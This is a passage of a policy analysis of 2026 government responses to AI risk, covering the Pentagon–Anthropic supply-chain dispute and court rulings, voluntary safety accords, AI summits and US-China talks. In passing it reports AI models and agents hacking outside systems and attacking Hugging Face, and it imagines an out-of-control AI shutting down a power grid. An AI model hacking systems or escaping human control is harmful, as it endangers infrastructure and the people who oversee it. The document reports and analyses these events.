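*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff had given their managers a more useful warning than Coxon's, because it was about a specific danger and came in time to prevent it. Officials don't seem to have heard of the warning until it was too late to act on it.

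Two days after Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI fired the three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Another, Jasmine Wang, says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error by the company's IT staff, and reported it within minutes.

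Koch and two co-authors see the dismissals as proof that self-policing doesn't work, since a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants to. They point out that on 12 September Altman had called giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees "a great idea". OpenAI could reply that a company can welcome evaluators and still punish employees who ignore its procedures.

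Whoever is right, the accord's third layer has a weakness. An outside auditor learns a lot from talking to staff, and after these dismissals a careful employee might say as little as possible. The accord, as reported, doesn't protect people who talk to the auditor.

### A first step or a way to avoid rules

Supporters of the accord can point to its text, which accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Amodei called it "a start" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point. Publishing safety frameworks was also voluntary at first, and California then required it of large developers by law. Legislators find it easier to require something that companies already do, and after a year of audits they would know which kinds find problems.

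On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It has 120 days to report, so its report would be due about 1 February 2027 if the period began that day. Its charter includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would fill one of the accord's largest gaps.

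Critics see the accord as a substitute for rules. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and ruled out federal AI regulation. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gives the new task force a role in enforcing the accord. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and a member of Congress who doesn't want to vote on a difficult bill can now say that the industry is already handling the problem.

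It is much harder to show that the accord stopped a binding rule. Johnson had shown no interest in a broad AI bill before the signing, and the House was about to recess. Members kept writing bills afterwards, some stricter than the earlier ones, and the FTC and the states continued their investigations and lawsuits. So far, the accord has mostly let the administration say that it acted.

The accord could do more to block rules in 2027. The Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 to get past a filibuster, and they are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A binding law will therefore need votes from some Republican senators, and probably Trump's signature. Both would be easier to get if the six companies asked Congress to turn their promises into law, and much harder if the companies argued that the accord had made a law unnecessary.

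## When the government moves first

In September 2026, a researcher's warning came before the government's response. In a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic earlier that year, the government acted first. Officials made a demand, the company refused it, and staff at rival companies protested. The roles were also unusual, because a developer was trying to limit what a government did with its model.

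### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of their later conflict. The Pentagon had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's approval.

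These limits caused no recorded trouble at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, however, the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy scattered records about people and then use a model to assemble them into a profile of nearly everyone. The word "lawful" gave Anthropic little reassurance because part of its complaint was about gaps in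 the law.

### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon and Anthropic then argued in the press for several weeks. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause.

He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he might designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole federal government. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

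Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March.

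Anthropic's refusal is one of the clearest triggers for any intervention against an AI developer. The orders came a day after Amodei made the refusal public. In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), three appeals judges called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation. The government's own records show no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the ultimatum. Suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms were not treated this way, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its place as a supplier.

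### What the label is for

Congress created the power to designate supply chain risks in 2010 because the military was buying more technology from a global industry. The law defines such a risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a typical case, a foreign manufacturer might hide a switch in equipment for a command center so that its government can turn the equipment off in a war. The Pentagon can exclude such a supplier without the hearing contractors normally get. In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that officials had never used the label against an American company before.

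A designation under this law only keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. It gives the defense secretary no power over other agencies, or over contractors' unrelated business. Hegseth's announcement went much further. Read literally, it would have stopped a company from selling boots to the army if it used Claude to answer customers' emails.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the US drug regulator. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Anthropic was suing the government, so it had an interest in a high estimate, but Judge Lin found that the government had not rebutted it.

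### Who protested, and when

The February letter in which employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic came months after the Pentagon's first demand and weeks after Hegseth's January memo, so it cannot have provoked them, and it didn't prevent the designation. Employees of both companies then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March, ten days after the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

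In California, 38 people who work in AI told the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about its dangers. Lin cited their brief as evidence that the government's actions would scare people out of speaking. But the government had not disputed that point, so the brief probably made little difference to the result.

These employees were in an awkward position because their own employers could take over the work Anthropic lost. The Pentagon also had little reason to back down in response to their protest, since it already had another supplier.

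Staff had more success in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would let its Maven contract expire in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's conduct, but the Pentagon continued the program with other companies.

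In 2026 Google signed an agreement for classified military work despite protests from its staff. One explanation is that refusing had become far more expensive. Google lost only one fairly small contract when it gave up Maven. After February 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms might lose its sales to every federal agency and defense contractor. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated as Anthropic had been.

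Fear can't be the whole explanation, though. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, a year before Hegseth's ultimatum, so its managers were already more willing to do such work. Hegseth's January memo also left companies little room to compromise, because it required the "any lawful use" clause in every contract. Staff who might once have persuaded managers to accept the work with limits now had to persuade them to refuse it.

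### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The results so far differ:

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
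| First decision | Temporary block, 26 March 2026 | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction blocks it | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

The California case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic. In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the supply chain law. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

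By August the government had abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had shown that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon is running it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. That left a more general fear that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found no evidence for this beyond the Pentagon's loss of trust.

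The four-page risk assessment was also weak. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself, although the rules gave that job to the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. These continuing talks are hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military, though government lawyers argued that they proved the dispute was never about Anthropic's speech. Lin concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext.

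Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and didn't affect the designation under FASCSA. Michael could therefore insist in early September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported.

The appeals court had been more deferential to the government from the start. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. It then upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

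The majority's reasoning depended on the word "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motive doesn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

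As evidence, the majority cited Claude's refusal of some tasks for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Neither seems very strong. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. The California record shows that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon before the February orders that the company had no objection.

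The court's definition is also very broad. It covers even a photocopier built not to copy banknotes, because the maker has limited what the product does, and many software companies build similar limits into their products. FASCSA still requires a national security risk and a finding that milder measures would not work, so officials couldn't exclude every such supplier. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. She thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage and had not meant to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

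Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

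A victory might come too late to restore much of the business. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reported.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, sums up the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

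This argument is partly persuasive. Few people would want a missile manufacturer to approve each target. Michael also says that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which would be impractical in the middle of a battle. But Anthropic denied wanting any say over operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

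The argument supports ending a contract much better than it supports what Hegseth and Trump did. It doesn't justify stopping agencies with no military role from using Claude. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

The argument for a narrower exclusion is stronger, because Claude was also part of other suppliers' products and the Pentagon could have cancelled its own contract and still depended on the model. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover subcontractors.

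Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views. Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's hostile statements in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The ultimatum supports the majority's view, since Hegseth told Amodei to accept a clause and did not tell him to stop talking.

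Both explanations are probably right about different measures. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude. Anger at its public criticism better explains why the government extended the punishment to its other agencies and to private companies. The appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion under FASCSA. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

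### Reducing a danger or securing obedience

A government may intervene to reduce the danger from an AI model, or to gain access to the model or make its developer obey. Officials can call either aim national security, and both can lead to the same legal measure. Several questions help tell them apart.

The most useful way to classify a government measure is by what the company would have to do to end it. If officials fear that a model helps criminals, the developer can fix its safeguards. In February, Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove two limits on Claude. Removing them would have made Claude available for more uses without making it safer. The June export control order is harder to classify, because Anthropic repaired a safeguard and promised to cooperate with the government before officials lifted the order.

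Another useful question is whether officials want less of the product or more. Hegseth threatened at the same meeting both to ban Claude as a risk and to requisition it as essential. A defender of Hegseth could argue that the threats were consistent, because the danger came from Anthropic's limits and either measure would have dealt with them. The defender may be right, but that would mean the Pentagon's aim was access.

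The scope and timing of a measure are also evidence of the government's motive. If Claude might have failed in combat, the military had the most urgent reason to stop using it. Yet the Pentagon gave itself six months, while the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude immediately. The Pentagon may have needed time to find a replacement, but that doesn't explain why the staffing office acted so quickly. Officials who worry about one product's risks should also worry about similar products, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

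No single answer is decisive, since officials often have several motives and may disagree. In this case, though, nearly all the evidence suggests that officials wanted access and obedience. The designation penalized a developer for keeping safeguards, so it would be a mistake to count it as action on AI safety.

The distinction also matters for the bills that would let officials stop dangerous models. Employees who want the government to restrain their companies have reason to worry that the government would use the same power to remove a company's own limits. The bills could guard against this by requiring officials to state in writing what danger they see and what change to the model would reduce it.

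## When diplomacy responds

The Pentagon had power over Anthropic as a large customer, and the Commerce Department did because the company operates under American law. No international body has that kind of power over an AI developer. Most such bodies deal only with governments, so diplomats who want to change what a company does must persuade its government to act. For frontier models, that nearly always means the United States or China.

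The UN Security Council is a partial exception. Member states have to carry out its binding resolutions, and it has used them to freeze the assets of companies linked to North Korea's weapons programs. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so one against OpenAI or DeepSeek is hard to imagine. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others asked the council in autumn 2026 for international cooperation and political oversight of AI. Either country could also veto a binding resolution on that request.

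Diplomats can still hold summits, write declarations and treaties, appoint scientists to establish the facts, and arrange talks between rivals. Much of this happens on a schedule. A meeting planned a year ahead will nearly always come soon after some alarming event, so it can look like a response when it isn't. It helps to check whether governments set the date before the event.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

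The first global summit on AI safety looks like a response to the warnings of spring 2023 as a whole. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Eight days later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The statement alone probably didn't cause the summit, because Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May.

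In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China, but none promised to restrict a model. Other steps taken around the summit had more effect. Governments agreed to support the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, and Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute. The American institute is now CAISI.

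After Bletchley, diplomacy followed the schedule of summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Seoul came closer than any other summit in the series to changing what developers do, and the fixed date of the next summit helped by giving the companies a deadline. But some of them had written frameworks before Seoul, and no government could punish a company that missed the deadline.

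The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was mostly about investment. French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Vance also accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for military intelligence and surveillance. China replied that it opposed "drawing ideological lines", according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development*.

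On 20 January, three weeks before the Paris summit, Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled American ones. No accident or scientific finding explains the change of subject between Seoul and Paris. Scheduling summits in advance can ensure that governments meet, but what they discuss depends largely on the politics of the moment.

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Several developers promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. More than 150 German professors used the occasion to demand red lines and binding safety standards, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos in April, after the summit, and the next one was not due until 2027, so governments had no summit in this series at which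 to discuss that summer's alarms.

### A treaty and a scientific panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. It had set up the negotiating committee by early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so this work too was mostly planned in advance. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it, but none had done so a year after it opened for signature.

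Even if it were in force, the treaty would have little direct effect on a frontier developer. It obliges governments to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply its rules to public authorities but can choose other measures for private companies. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

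In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that governments had promised the previous September. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who write a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military AI. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell a government how to respond. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027.

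A shared account of the facts could still be valuable to rivals who don't trust each other's scientists. The panel's weakness is that it can't compel developers to share what they know about their models. In February 2026, the United States, where most of those developers are, also voted against appointing the panel's members.

### Europe after the June order

The order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's models gave other governments a direct grievance, because a decision by one American department cost their citizens and companies a service overnight. Yet there is little public sign that any government did more than discuss it.

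Germany is not a clear exception. Its National Security Council, in which the chancellor meets ministers and security chiefs, founded an AI safety institute that June to analyse advanced models and work with similar institutes abroad. This was not a response to the order, because Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026) reported it on 8 June, four days before the order. On 6 July the council discussed a "strategic" approach to advanced models. *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Ukraine und KI* (2026) notes that the government gave no further details, so the order may or may not have been on the agenda.

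Foreign governments stayed quiet partly because the order lasted only 18 days, and diplomats usually need longer than that to arrange a meeting. These governments also had little to bargain with. Most presumably wanted the models back, and a public quarrel with Washington was unlikely to get them back sooner.

The September warnings drew a quicker response, at least in words. On 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the German government said it took the warnings very seriously. A spokesman favoured solutions through the G7 group of rich democracies, and the digital ministry pointed to the new safety institute, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026). The institute was the only concrete measure the ministry mentioned, and it predated the warnings by three months. Berlin also thought effective oversight would need both the United States and China,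 according to a Russian state outlet, RT en Español's *Alemania advierte de un "escenario de amenaza completamente nuevo" con la IA* (2026). If that account is accurate, the G7 is an odd choice of forum, since China isn't a member.

At the UN on 26 September, Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, criticised AI companies' reliance on voluntary commitments and called for better testing before release and for the reporting of security flaws, according to ntv's *Wadephul warnt UN vor KI-Risiken* (2026). Three days later, six American companies signed another voluntary commitment at the White House.

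On 3 November Germany's National Security Council continued to expand the government's ability to respond to crises, taking account of recent developments in AI safety, according to *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Nato-Verteidigungsplanungen*. This is sensible for a country without leading AI companies. It prepares Germany for an accident but does not make American or Chinese developers more careful.

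EU leaders first discussed AI in depth in Dublin on 13 November, 66 days after Coxon's resignation. Ireland held the EU's rotating presidency and would probably have hosted an informal summit anyway, so the warnings can't explain the date, though they may have affected the agenda. The leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral. Mensch asked for speed, funding and close coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

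Most of what followed the Dublin discussion concerned money. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe was mobilising about €30 billion for seven large computing centers and needed at least €500 billion in investment for "tech sovereignty". She promised a financing proposal, and the leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. On safety, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places where the EU could promote international standards.

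None of this restricts a developer, but the EU already has a law that can, and the Commission can enforce it without a summit's approval. A note prepared for the meeting listed advanced models among the products for which Europe depends on foreign suppliers. The June order shows what such dependence can mean. If the order has a lasting effect on European policy, that effect seems more likely to be increased spending on European models than a protest.

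### Beijing's answer to Amodei

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September to the essay Amodei had published two days earlier. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had argued there that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

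The Chinese and American governments were both worried about AI, and each described the other as a large part of the problem. The head of China's Ministry of State Security called for the country to work faster on a system for managing AI security risks, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A top Chinese security official also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back others. Days earlier, American agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of Claude and GPT through distillation.

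### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments had tried to talk about AI before. When their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which the Washington think tank Brookings calls a mismatch. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then, and adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

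Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", including terrorists and criminals. He said the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Beijing confirmed on 19 May that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue (SCMP, 2026).

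The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI was part of a round of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" while the Chinese government called it AI.

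The White House announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents gave no date for it to open, and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he also said he would rather not open up American technology while the country was ahead.

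The evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted the announcement 17 days later is weak. The two leaders had agreed on a dialogue in May, and Trump dismissed the September warnings as a hoax. The incident channel is the newer part of the announcement, and the summer's break-ins by AI agents are a better explanation for it. On 3 September, five days before Coxon spoke, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) cited the growing number of such incidents as a reason for talks. But Xiao is a scholar at Tsinghua University, not an official, and neither government seems to have said publicly what prompted the channel.

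Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed.

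Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed not to let AI take "major military actions" autonomously (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). That is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but much looser. Nobody has defined a "major" action, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The agreement covers only military use of AI and places no requirements on developers.

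The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December.

### Does a treaty need a disaster?

Some people expect governments to make a binding agreement only after a catastrophe. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted governments to work out the dangerous scenarios beforehand.

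The same reasoning applies to civilian AI. A binding limit requires each rival to give up a possible advantage, and a government will do that only if it fears the technology more than it fears the other country. Forecasts rarely create such fear, because each side suspects the other's warnings are a trick to slow it down. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay fits this pattern. A disaster that frightened both sides would be much harder to dismiss than a forecast.

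People usually cite nuclear weapons as the precedent for diplomacy on AI, and those who reply to them usually cite ozone. Each lag is the time from the alarm to the day governments adopted an agreement or opened it for signature.

| Agreement | Alarm | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 20 June 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 8 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 9 months |
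| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1 July 1968 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Almost 23 years |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 26 September 1986 | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 5 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 16 September 1987 | Discovery of the ozone hole, published May 1985 | 28 months |

The nuclear cases support the argument less than people often assume. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 killed tens of thousands of people at once, and the United States proposed international control of atomic energy the following year. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a near miss in which no city was destroyed, finally led to quick agreements between the two countries.

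The Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't follow a recent disaster either. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they could agree on that while still competing with each other. Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors is similar, and rivals may find it easier to accept than a limit on themselves.

The analogy with nuclear arms control fails on enforcement. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, and governments may be able to detect a training run that needs a huge data center. But anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them onto ordinary drives. Nuclear weapons also have no commercial use, whereas a country's hospitals and banks may rely on the same model that worries its government.

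Opponents of the disaster-first view point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two chemists had proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. When governments adopted the protocol, scientists still hadn't settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown through the hole announced strong evidence that CFCs were the cause.

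The Montreal Protocol is a good example of precaution, but it doesn't show that governments will act when nothing has alarmed them. The ozone hole was frightening, and the public had heard about it two years earlier. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole had little influence on the talks because nobody could yet explain it, but it probably had some. It is safer to conclude that governments can agree before there is proof or many victims.

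Ozone depletion is also an easier problem than AI in several ways. CFCs gave no country a military advantage. Chemical companies could profit by developing and selling substitutes, while AI developers have no harmless substitute for a more capable model. Scientists could check the results by measuring gases in the air. One helpful similarity is that a handful of companies make frontier models, just as a handful made most CFCs.

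The most useful part of the Montreal Protocol may be the way it tightened its limits over time. It first required the parties to cut CFCs by only about half and to review the evidence at least every four years. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely. A first AI agreement could likewise set a modest limit and a date for revising it, which would suit a technology that changes between meetings.

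Another problem with waiting for an AI disaster is that the rivals may not see it as shared. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents were attacking it in July. If an unknown AI system shut down a power grid in China, Beijing might well suspect an American attack. The disaster would then make an agreement less likely. If the system was truly out of control, there might be no chance to negotiate afterwards.

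The Chernobyl convention is probably the closest model for what the United States and China have started. It requires countries to promptly tell others about a nuclear accident that could send radiation across their borders. The Soviet Union had admitted the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted the convention within five months of the accident, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines in 1985 on which accidents to report and what information to exchange. American and Chinese officials could write similar guidelines for AI before they need them.
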